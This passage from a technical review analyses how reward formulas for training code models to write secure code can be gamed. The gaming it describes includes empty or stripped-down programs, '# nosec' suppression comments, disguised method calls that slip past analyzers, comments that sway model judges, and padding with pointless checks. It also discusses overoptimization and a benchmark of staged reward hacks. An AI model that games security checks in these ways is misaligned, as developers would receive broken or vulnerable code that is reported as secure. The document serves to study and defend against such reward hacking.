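| SafeSQL, 0.5B | 41% → 35% | 54% → 100% | 34% → 65% |
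| SafeSQL, 3B | 60% → 55% | 46% → 100% | 19% → 45% |
| SafeSQL, 7B | 65% → 64% | 88% → 100% | 29% → 36% |

On SecCodePLT+, the two smaller models lost almost half of their working programs while their security scores rose to 90 percent or more. The 7B model lost none. On SafeSQL, where the safe form is a small change to the query, all three models kept most of their working programs. So the collapse to empty code isn't inevitable, and it seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. REAL's penalty of −1 for answers that don't run may also help prevent it. An empty answer gives the tests nothing to call, so the penalty should apply, provided Yao and colleagues kept it in these runs.

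The worst case came from the maintainability tasks in APPS+. After training, the 0.5B model passed the quality check on 518 of 519 problems, but the number it solved fell from 102 to 23.

A program can also do most of the job and leave out the part that could go wrong. Suppose a model adds one line to version B of the lookup function, so that it returns an empty list for any name that contains something other than letters:

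```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    if not name.isalpha(): return []
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cur.fetchall()
```

This program passes the security test and the three functional tests with alice, bob and dave, and an analyzer finds nothing to flag. But it can't find O'Reilly or anyone whose entry includes a space. No combination of the checks described so far would lower its reward, because the functional tests include no unusual but legitimate names.

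Nobody appears to have counted how often models learn during training to strip down code to earn a security reward. The fall in working programs on SecCodePLT+ is consistent with this behavior, but Yao and colleagues did not sort the broken programs by cause. Le and colleagues made FALCON's training reward lenient partly to prevent it. Tests of finished models have found stripped-down code, but those models were trained with other methods.

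### Flaws that the checker cannot see

Every checker has blind spots, and they differ. Version D of the lookup function passes the one-line security test, but an analyzer would flag it, because the name still flows into the query. The reverse also happens. Consider this variant of version A:

```python
run = getattr(cur, "exe" + "cute")
run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The first line fetches the database cursor's `execute` method under another name. A rule that looks for calls to `cur.execute` may miss the query on the second line, but any attack with a quotation mark would still succeed. A model is unlikely to invent this trick, but more ordinary changes can have the same effect, such as moving the query into a helper function that the analyzer doesn't follow.

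The evidence that training exploits blind spots is indirect but fairly strong. Le and colleagues tracked each model's training reward alongside its results on held-out functional and security tests. When they trained the 3B model with REAL's analyzer or the learned judge SecCodePRM, its training reward kept improving while its held-out joint rate peaked and then fell. They call this overoptimization, meaning that beyond some point, a higher score on an imperfect measure goes with a worse result on what the measure stands for. They did not examine the programs to see what the models had learned, so the decline could come from hidden flaws, lost function or both.

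The repair experiment on CWEval described earlier showed a similar gap without any training. For each source of feedback, the table compares the progress on that source's own measure with the change in the joint rate on hidden tests, in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Gain in programs it judged secure | Gain in joint rate on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's executed attacks | 33.3 | 25.2 |
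| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Model reading the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by the attacker model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

A developer who relied on the model that read the source code would have seen clear progress when there was none. However, models reading source code flagged about half of the secure cases in the same benchmark, so many revisions may have been harmless edits in response to false alarms. The result therefore does not prove that the revised code fooled the judge.

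### Comments that silence a tool

Analyzers let programmers mark a warning as reviewed by writing a comment next to the code. Bandit skips findings on a line that carries the comment `# nosec`, and Semgrep does the same for `# nosemgrep`. Both tools honor these comments by default. If a reward comes from Bandit with its ordinary settings, this line from version A therefore counts as clean:

```python
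cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")  # nosec
```

Such comments are common in public code, so a model has probably seen them in pretraining and may write one occasionally. Each time it did, the vulnerable program would score as well as version B, and training would make the comment more frequent. If the final evaluation used the same tool with the same settings, it would miss the vulnerability too.

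No published training run appears to report a model using comments to silence a security scanner, so the risk is still theoretical, but it is easy to remove. Bandit's `--ignore-nosec` and Semgrep's `--disable-nosem` options make the scanners report findings despite such comments. A training system can also delete all comments before scanning the code, which works for tools without such an option. *SecureCodeRL* describes a reward based on Bandit scans and does not mention `--ignore-nosec`, though its evaluation had no warnings to silence.

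### Code that misleads a model judge

A judge that reads source code also reads its comments, variable names and error messages, which don't change what the program does. In the CodePrefBench experiment described earlier, leaving comments in the code cut one judge's accuracy on security by more than twelve points. The effect could be larger if training favored comments that describe a query as validated.

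*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well models recognize gamed code in general. It lists 54 types of reward hack in coding, including hardcoded values, floods of comments and needless type hints. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, with instructions to let each hack emerge gradually and to avoid obvious cases. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81 percent. The final benchmark, TRACE, has 517 conversations, of which 249 contain no reward hack.

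The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 45 percent when it judged one conversation at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. These scores are F1 averaged over the honest and hacked classes, although Deshpande and colleagues present the 63 percent as the share of hacks detected. Random guessing would score around 50 percent on a set with about equal numbers of both, so judging conversations one at a time was of little use. Models also did worse on hacks that require understanding what the code is for than on hacks visible in its form, whereas human reviewers did well on both.

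TRACE contains staged hacks, so it doesn't show that models learn these hacks in training. It also covers many kinds of reward hacking, whereas a judge looking for one named vulnerability has a narrower task. Still, the results suggest that a general-purpose model reading the code is a weak final check against reward hacking.

### The same programs under different formulas

Part of the problem is how a training system combines the functional and security scores. To compare formulas, we need one more program, which is secure and runs without errors but returns the wrong thing:

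```python
# Version E: safe query, wrong result
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cur.fetchone()
```

`fetchone` returns a single row, or None if there is no match, but the tests expect a list, so Version E fails all three.

REAL's reward is a weighted average, with a separate rule for programs that don't run:

```
r = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function
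r = −1   if the program does not run
```

Here r_quality is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and r_function is the share of functional tests passed. With equal weights, version B gets 1. Version A passes the tests but not the detector and gets 0.5. Version E passes the detector but none of the tests and also gets 0.5, so a working but vulnerable program gets the same reward as a safe program that does nothing useful.

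Version C, whose body is just `return []`, earns an even higher reward than version A. It passes the test for dave, so its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.67. It would score below version A only if α were less than 0.4. Version B still has the highest reward at any weight strictly between 0 and 1, so the average gives the most reward to a correct, secure program whenever the model can write one.

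Gaming becomes a problem on tasks the model usually can't solve. Suppose that on a hard task, a model's honest attempts are always secure, but they work 30 percent of the time, crash 10 percent of the time, and fail every test the other 60 percent. Their average reward is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Returning an empty list earns 0.67 every time, so training would favor it. Tests that no constant answer can pass would remove this advantage.

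The average worked much better than the detector alone. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model wrote working programs 75.6 percent of the time when trained with REAL's combined reward and 34.2 percent when trained with the detector's reward alone, while nearly the same share passed the detector (82.9 and 83.5 percent). The combined reward also raised the 0.5B model's share of working programs from 7.3 to 58.5 percent. About 40 percent of the smaller model's programs were still secure but not working, compared with 21 percent for the 7B model.

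Multiplying the two scores removes the tie. Version B gets 1 × 1 = 1, version A gets 1 × 0 = 0, and version E gets 0 × 1 = 0. A program can no longer earn anything by being secure and useless. The disadvantage is that few answers earn a reward early in training. The untrained 7B model produced a working, secure program on SecCodePLT+ only 11 percent of the time. If a GRPO group has eight answers, as in the runs by Le and colleagues, the chance that all eight fail at least one condition is 0.89⁸, or about 39 percent. For the 0.5B model it is 74 percent. When all the rewards in a group are zero, the model learns nothing from it. Because some tasks are much harder than others, the real shares would be higher still. (Using the fraction of tests passed as the functional score softens this, but then version C earns a third of a point again.)

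A compromise is to keep the average but count the security part only if the program passes every test. Version E then gets 0, version A keeps its 0.5, and partly working programs still earn partial credit for function. But while the model rarely passes all the tests, this rule works like a tests-only reward, and the model could get into the habit of writing insecure code before the security part has any effect. Yao, Le and their colleagues don't report trying either this rule or the product.

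### When partial credit favors the wrong program

*SecureCodeRL* instead gives more partial credit. A program that parses gets a functional score of 0.2, one that runs without an error gets 0.4, and one that prints anything gets 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. The total reward is 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times the security score from Bandit.

If each version of the lookup is wrapped in a small program that reads a name and prints the result, version E prints a wrong answer and gets a reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. An empty file parses and runs, so it gets 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. Version A works, but if Bandit's findings reduce its security score to zero, its reward is 0.6 and it ranks last, below the empty file. With a milder penalty, version A could rank higher, but it overtakes version E only if its security score stays above 0.4.

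The stages work as intended for a model that often fails to print its answer, but they become a problem when combined with a security score that gives full credit to every program without risky code. The simplest fix is to withhold the security score from programs that pass no tests.

SRCode, by Quan and colleagues, uses no tests, but its reward can be gamed in a different way. It adds 0.2 for each safeguard token and subtracts at most 0.2 in total for a vulnerable program. Version B has five marked tokens and earns 1.0. A version of A with a pointless check on the length of the name might get ten marked tokens, for a bonus of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.2. The vulnerable program would then earn 1.8 from these terms, and adding more checks would increase its reward.

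The score from the separate reward model could offset the incentive to pad programs for a larger bonus. Quan and colleagues don't report any padding, and their models improved on benchmarks that run tests, so the incentive may have had little effect at this scale. Capping the total bonus per program would remove the incentive.

### SecCoderX's length and structure terms

Wu and colleagues also train without functional tests and rely on the comparison with the untrained model's answer. The complete reward behind SecCoderX is

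```
r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)
```

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the correct format.
- r_vul is 2 if the judge finds the program secure and 0 otherwise.
- r_len is 1 if the program is between 30 percent shorter and 50 percent longer than the untrained model's answer, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 percent shorter, and −2 outside that range.
- r_ast measures similarity of structure, from 0 to 1. Software parses both programs into syntax trees, removes names such as `find_user`, and counts how many parts of the old tree also appear in the new one.

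If the untrained model wrote version A, and version B has a structural similarity of 0.8 to it, version B gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. Version A gets 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. An empty answer that the judge considers secure gets 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3, so the formula discourages empty code.

Version E, however, also gets 7.6, because it has the same length as version B and differs from it only in the name of one method, which the comparison ignores. The reward doesn't distinguish a correct program from a broken one with the same shape, because it is computed without running them.

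The table puts the formulas side by side. Only the order within a row matters, since the scales differ.

| Reward formula | B: works, secure | A: works, vulnerable | E: secure, fails every test | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL, equal weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 if it counts as not running |
| Product of the two scores | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security counted only if all tests pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
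| *SecureCodeRL*, full Bandit penalty for A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| SecCoderX, similarity 0.8 | 7.6 | 2 | 7.6 | −3 |

SecCoderX's formula has other gaps. Wu and colleagues define length as the number of lines and don't mention excluding comments. An answer containing only comments, with as many lines as the original, would get 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 if the judge accepted it as secure, three times the reward of version A. Yao and colleagues saw their model produce answers close to this. A program that returns an empty list on its first line and keeps the old body below, where it never runs, would score close to the maximum of 8 because almost all of the old tree remains.

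The formula can also penalize good repairs. A secure program that is 60 percent longer than the original, with a similarity of 0.8, gets 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.2 = −6.2, which is less than the empty answer gets. Wu and colleagues exclude tasks whose original has fewer than five lines, but adding three lines to a five-line original still crosses the limit. A secure program that is 40 percent shorter, perhaps because a library function replaces handwritten code, gets 0.7, which is less than the vulnerable original gets.

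Wu and colleagues tested the terms by leaving them out one at a time. The figures are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over CWEval and CyberSecEval.

| Reward | Judged secure | Functional score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Full formula | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Without the length term | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
| Without the structure term | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
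| Without the format term | 55.4% | 54.6% | 36.4% |

Removing the structure term lowered the functional score by 5.5 points, so comparing syntax trees seems to preserve some function even though no tests are run. It also made the programs slightly more secure, so the effective safety rate changed by only half a point, or about one CWEval task.

The result for the length term is harder to explain. Removing it raised the functional score slightly and eliminated almost all of the security gain. If the term were the main barrier to empty code, removing it should have produced more secure and less functional programs. Wu and colleagues suggest that without the limit the model has too many kinds of program to explore, while the limit keeps it looking for small local repairs. They don't test this, or say what happens to the last part of the formula, which multiplies by the length term, when that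 term is removed. The ablation therefore gives no evidence that the length term prevented empty code, although the arithmetic shows that the term would discourage it.

### Safeguards outside the formula

Even a good formula depends on its checkers. One precaution is to keep a second checker out of the reward and track whether its results also improve. Le and colleagues found the decline at 3B this way, by grading the models throughout training with tests that were not used in the reward. A developer who saw such a decline could stop training at the peak. The second checker would then influence which model the developer keeps, so an unbiased final evaluation needs a third.

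*SecureCodeRL* has a small example of how ambiguous such a warning can be. Alongside Bandit, it counted matches for a few simple text patterns associated with risky code. The count rose for the model trained longest, while Bandit still found nothing. *SecureCodeRL* attributes the rise to longer and more varied programs and treats the pattern count as a debugging aid, but 20 programs per model are too few to tell whether that explanation is right.

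Rewarding the model for satisfying several checkers at once helps only if they fail in different ways. REAL's analyzer and the learned judge both read source code and never see the program run, and in the runs by Le and colleagues they did no better together than the analyzer alone. Adding executed attacks to either one helped a lot, but the better partner changed with model size:

| Added to executed attacks | Joint rate, 3B | Joint rate, 7B |
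|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| REAL's analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Learned judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Averaging is also a lenient way to combine checkers, because a program that one flags and the other clears still gets half of the security reward. Le and colleagues mention earlier work in which a conservative use of several reward models, such as taking the lowest score, reduced overoptimization. They tried only the average. A stricter rule might have worked better with the analyzer and the judge, but it would also cause more false alarms, since a mistake by either checker could fail a safe program.

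Rewards based on executed attacks are harder to game with persuasive comments. When FALCON serves as a training reward, no language model reads the code or the record of the run, so comments can't influence the reward. A model could still exploit FALCON's generous treatment of doubtful cases. A program keeps the full security reward if no probe produces usable evidence, so a program that the probes can't call counts as secure. However, the functional tests usually call the same function and would fail too, so the program would lose the other half of its reward. Le and colleagues suggest renewing the fixed set of probes from time to time, but they have not yet tested this.

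Comparing answers may also make a judge harder to fool. Deshpande and colleagues modeled their group comparisons on GRPO, which already produces several answers to each task, and found that models spotted hacks more easily when a group contained more honest runs. If that holds in training, a judge is most likely to catch a trick while it is still rare, because most answers in the group are still honest.

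Developers can also attack the reward before training starts. Rajan did this for functional tests by having a model look for wrong patches that pass them. It would also work for a security reward to have a strong model look for programs that score well but are vulnerable or useless, then run each one to confirm it. Developers can start without a model, since scoring an empty file, a constant answer and version E by hand reveals most of the gaps described above. To catch tricks that emerge later, they could add entries for suppression comments and unreachable code to the list of test-passing shortcuts used by the monitor in *The Verification Horizon*.

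Finally, people can read a sample of the highest-scoring programs. The rarer the trick, the more programs they need to read. If 5 percent of high-scoring programs use it, a random sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. If 1 percent use it, the chance is only 39 percent. The readers also have to recognize the trick. The engineers who reviewed TRACE agreed well on whether a conversation contained a hack (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Empty code and suppression comments are at least as easy to spot, but subtle vulnerabilities are harder. Developers in the CodePrefBench study judged most pairs of secure and vulnerable programs to be equally secure, so an audit for hidden flaws needs security specialists. No team that trained on a security reward appears to have published such an audit.

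## Do the reported security gains hold up under independent tests?

When outside researchers retested several of the older methods for secure code, some of the reported gains shrank or turned into losses. Teams usually test their own methods, with tools they choose themselves. Much of the difference arises because teams score security and functional correctness on different programs, or grade a model with the same tool used to train it.

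### Two ways to overstate a gain

Suppose a model writes secure code on 80 percent of security tasks and working code on 80 percent of ordinary coding problems. If both figures came from the same programs, between 60 and 80 percent of those programs would be both secure and working. But the figures come from different programs, so the share on the security tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, because the model may write broken code mainly on those tasks.

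In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CoSec, a method in which a small security-trained model influences the main model's choice of each token. They measured security (S) as the share of programs for vulnerability-prone tasks that passed CodeQL's checks, leaving out programs that didn't compile. They measured function (P) as the share of HumanEval's 164 short Python problems that the model solved, and combined the two as 2SP/(S + P). On Llama 3.1 8B, at the middle of three settings for how much the output varies, CoSec raised S from 68.8 to 77.4 percent and lowered P only from 36.7 to 36.1 percent. The combined score rose from 47.9 to 49.2.

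The team also used CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 tasks with unit tests, in which two analyzers, CodeQL and SonarQube, scan the same programs that the tests run. CoSec lowered the joint rate on seven of the eight models, including Llama, where it fell from 45.9 to 27.3 percent. The team's own method, SafeEdit, raised the joint rate on all eight models, from 44.3 to 50.3 percent on average. SafeEdit edits a small part of the model's weights, then fine-tunes the model on ordinary coding while holding the edited weights near their new values.

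Grading a model with the analyzer used in its training reward causes a different error. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 60 of them vulnerable, and the analyzer catches 45 and misses 15. It passes 55 programs. Training then eliminates all 45 warnings, but the model makes only 20 of these programs safe and leaves the other 25 vulnerable in forms the analyzer doesn't recognize. The analyzer now passes all 100, a gain of 45 points, while secure programs have risen only from 40 to 60. A checker that misses different flaws would catch some of the remaining 40. REAL is open to this error because the detector used in its training also graded the finished models.

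### Four older methods on the same programs

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, retested four methods, none of which uses a reinforcement-learning reward:

- SVEN trains a set of vectors on vulnerable and fixed code and puts them in front of the prompt to steer the model toward secure programs.
- SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on vulnerable and fixed programs mixed with general coding examples.
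- CodeGuard+, published together with the benchmark of that name, changes how the model picks its next token so that secure sequences win, and adds security hints to the prompt.
- PromSec scans the generated code with a tool such as Bandit, repairs it with a separate network, has the language model turn the repaired code into a new prompt, and repeats this until the tool finds nothing.

The evaluation of these methods used five small open models, plus GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o for PromSec. The 2,341 Python tasks came from BigCodeBench, which has its own unit tests, and from an extended version of SecCodePLT, for which a language model wrote the test inputs. Each program went through both the functional tests and three security analyzers: CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit.

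CodeQL passed nearly every program, including those from the untrained models, which leaves a method almost no room to show an improvement. It gave no warnings for 98.8 percent of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder wrote for BigCodeBench, compared with 74.8 percent for Bandit and 65.4 percent for Bearer. On the SecCodePLT tasks, Bandit rated two models as more secure with PromSec, while Bearer rated them as less secure. PromSec optimizes against Bandit, so we would expect this result if the method partly learned to satisfy that tool.

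Dai and colleagues also inspected a random sample of programs from one SVEN-trained model by hand. They report a sample of 44 programs, but the published counts add up to 42, and half of those 42 were vulnerable.

| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | Safe programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reading the code | 20 | 18 |
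| Llama 3.3 70B, reading the code | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Even if no two of the three analyzers caught the same program, together they would find only 14, so all three miss at least a third of the vulnerable programs. The Llama model flagged everything, so it is useless as a judge.

The hand labels are also debatable. As an example of a flaw that CodeQL missed, the team shows a function that runs a shell script chosen by the caller without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run the provided backup script, so any correct program has to do something similar.

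### Security by deletion

One of the team's examples shows how a method can raise a security score without securing anything. Asked to create files with random numbers in them, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a program that passed every test but built file paths from outside input without checking the paths. With CodeGuard+, the same model wrote only the import lines and the function's header, which still counts as secure.

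The security methods often eliminated warnings but broke the programs. Judging by the published percentages, the untrained DeepSeek model wrote 146 BigCodeBench programs that worked but triggered a warning. SVEN eliminated the warnings in 69 of them but also broke them. PromSec did the same to 63, CodeGuard+ to 31 and SafeCoder to 20. Dai and colleagues read these 183 programs and found that in about 143 the model had removed the risky code. Others contained nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated many times.

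PromSec's results on the two OpenAI models show the effect on the joint rate, the share of programs that pass all their tests and that none of the three analyzers flags.

| BigCodeBench | No Bandit warning | No Bearer warning | Working | Working and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75% → 85% | 64% → 73% | 51% → 32% | 32% → 24% |
| GPT-4o | 75% → 75% | 64% → 69% | 60% → 46% | 38% → 36% |

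In the first two columns, GPT-3.5-Turbo's code is about nine points more secure with PromSec, but the joint rate falls by almost eight points.

Hardening methods also occasionally introduce flaws. On average, about 4 percent of the BigCodeBench programs that were secure before hardening became insecure afterward. For a task that copies a spreadsheet, Qwen2.5-Coder originally used a library to read and save the file, but with CodeGuard+ it passed the file names to a shell command, which allows command injection.

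CodeGuard+ was the only method that noticeably raised the joint rate on some models (CodeLlama and Mistral), but it had an advantage because the team chose its security hints based on the weaknesses that the scanners had found in the untrained model's code. The SecCodePLT results deserve less weight, because even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7 percent of the tasks. The expected outputs come from running a reference solution, so some correct programs may fail because they return their answer in a different form.

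### When every checker has to agree

A stricter rule counts a program as secure only if it passes every available check. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. The checks were CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o as a judge, and the unit tests. SVEN ran on CodeGen, SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B and PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Attempts that produced no code counted as failures.

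| Method | Secure by CodeQL | Secure by Bandit | Secure by GPT-4o | Working and secure by unit tests | Published consensus | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 15.5% | 60.0% |

In the headline results, SVEN fell from 66.3 percent, as measured by CodeQL, to 7.0 percent, and SafeCoder fell from 54.6 to 10.2 percent. The text attributes the 54.6 percent to CodeQL, but the results table lists it under Bandit and gives 64.8 percent for CodeQL.

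The consensus column has a more serious problem. If every check has to accept a program, the consensus rate can't be higher than the lowest rate among the checks, yet for all three methods it is higher than the unit-test rate. For SVEN and SafeCoder it is nearly identical to GPT-4o's rate, so the published consensus may not include the unit tests at all. If the unit-test figures are right, the true consensus rates are at most 5.8, 3.0 and 13.3 percent. These lower rates strengthen the finding that the analyzers accepted far too many programs, but the published consensus figures are unreliable.

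The low rates also don't show that the methods did harm, because the comparison doesn't include the same models without those methods. CodeGen, the model underlying SVEN, is old and weak at programming. Its 2.7-billion-parameter version solves 14.0 percent of HumanEval problems on the first attempt without SVEN and 11.7 percent with it. Much of SVEN's low rate may therefore come from CodeGen.

In one failure, the task was to read data from a web request. PromSec's program treated the request as a dictionary and crashed as soon as the tests called it. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified the program as secure.

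Tessa and colleagues also rewrote the code comments in the prompts as a beginner's informal questions. SVEN's security score on its original benchmark then fell by 9 points from 93.7 percent, and SafeCoder's fell by about 3 points from 89.0 percent. PromSec's score rose slightly, and it rose further, from 88 to 98 percent, when they inserted 200 lines of code that never runs. These scores come from static analyzers alone. On CodeSecEval, PromSec's CodeQL score stayed at 99.6 percent with the informal questions, but the share of its programs that passed the unit tests for function and security fell from 13.3 to 4.8 percent.

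### CWEval and the scores of a competitor

CWEval avoids both errors because it runs functional and security tests on the same program and uses no analyzer or judge that a team could have trained against.

CWEval's weakness is that it has only 119 tasks. With one attempt per task, a joint rate of 35 percent has a margin of error of nearly 9 points in either direction. Comparing two models on the same tasks narrows the margin, but a difference of two or three points still means little. Some teams use only part of the benchmark, which widens the margin.

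SecCoderX compares its own method with SafeCoder and ProSec on CWEval and CyberSecEval. ProSec trains on preference pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. The table shows the effective safety rate, which weights each secure program by how well it works.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | SafeCoder | ProSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, CyberSecEval | 21.0% | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | 19.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
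| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CyberSecEval | 26.5% | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CWEval | 30.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CyberSecEval | 32.0% | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval | 32.9% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

Both methods did worse than the untrained model in every row. On security alone, they looked successful on CyberSecEval, where the share of safe programs rose for all three models. On CWEval, which attacks the programs, that share fell for all three. Some of the decline may come from programs that no longer run, since a program has to run to pass a security test.

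ProSec's results on CodeLlama show why functional correctness has to be measured on the security tasks themselves. The model solved 26.0 percent of HumanEval+ problems both before and after training, but its functional score on the CyberSecEval tasks fell from 36.3 to 13.9 percent. HumanEval+ did show a decline when the model had ten attempts per problem, from 57.3 to 34.8 percent.

These measurements come from Wu and colleagues, who had an interest in finding faults with rival methods. The functional scores on CyberSecEval are also only a language model's estimates, but those on CWEval come from tests and show the same trend. ProSec was at a particular disadvantage on the 7B Qwen model. Its developers had released no version for that model, so Wu and colleagues trained one with pairs that ProSec had generated for CodeLlama. ProSec is meant to correct a model's own mistakes, but these pairs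 were based on CodeLlama's mistakes.

SafeCoder's poor result is easier to trust because others found the same. PurpCode, which also proposes a rival method, reports the same kind of drop on CWEval. Dai and colleagues, who were not promoting a method of their own, found that SafeCoder lowered the joint rate on BigCodeBench for every model they tried.

### The reinforcement-learning methods by the same standard

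Neither Dai and colleagues nor Tessa and colleagues tested a method that uses reinforcement learning, so the evidence for these methods comes mainly from their own developers. The developers' evaluations can be compared by whether they included a checker that was not part of the reward.

| Method and model sizes | Security signal in training | Check outside the reward | Result of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
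| REAL, 0.5B to 7B | Own detector | Functional and security tests, run by FALCON's team on models that it trained with REAL's analyzer | Joint rate 38.8% (3B) and 57.1% (7B) |
| PurpCode, 14B and 32B | CodeGuru | CodeQL on CodeLMSec; tests on CWEval's Python tasks | No warning 39.6% → 98.4%; joint rate 48% → 52% (14B) |
| SecCoderX, 3B and 7B | Trained judge | Tests on CWEval | Effective safety rate changed by −0.9 to +3.9 points |
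| SRCode, 3B to 7B | Teacher model and a reward model | Tests on CWEval | Joint rate 28.9% → 38.5% in C and C++, 45.0% → 54.2% in Python (7B) |
| FALCON, 3B and 7B | Generated attacks | The benchmark's own functional and security tests | Joint rate 49.3% (3B) and 68.7% (7B) |

The REAL row is the closest to a replication. Yao and colleagues, grading with their detector, reported joint rates on SecCodePLT+ of 60.4 percent for the 3B model and 61.6 percent for the 7B model. Under real tests, the other team's 7B model scored within five points of Yao's 7B result, but its 3B model scored more than 20 points below Yao's 3B result. The two teams used different training algorithms, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the detector. Still, the original score seems less reliable for the 3B model than for the 7B model.

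A checker that isn't part of the reward can still have the same weaknesses as the reward. CodeGuru and CodeQL both analyze code without running it, and PurpCode's large gain on CodeLMSec almost disappeared on CWEval's tests. SRCode's gains are more convincing because they come from tests of both function and security, though the tests cover few tasks.

SecCoderX's best result was on the 3B Qwen model, where the number of safe programs on CWEval rose from 39 to 50 out of 119. The effective safety rate rose from 30.4 to 34.3 percent, but the functional score fell from 59.1 to 56.5 percent.

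These methods did little harm to ordinary coding ability, unlike the older ones. SafeCoder lowered the 3B Qwen model's HumanEval+ score from 75.0 to 54.3 percent, and ProSec lowered the 7B model's from 79.9 to 59.5. SecCoderX raised all three models' first-attempt scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar benchmark, by 2 to 5 points. With ten attempts, however, its scores fell in three of the six comparisons, by up to 4.5 points, so the models may have lost some variety in their answers. PurpCode and SRCode had little effect on such scores. REAL's detector also seems to have done little harm, since the 7B model wrote nearly as many working programs on SecCodePLT+ with it as with functional tests alone.

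All five methods trained models on single functions or short programs. FALCON's small gains on SusVibes's repository tasks came from giving feedback to already trained models, not from training.
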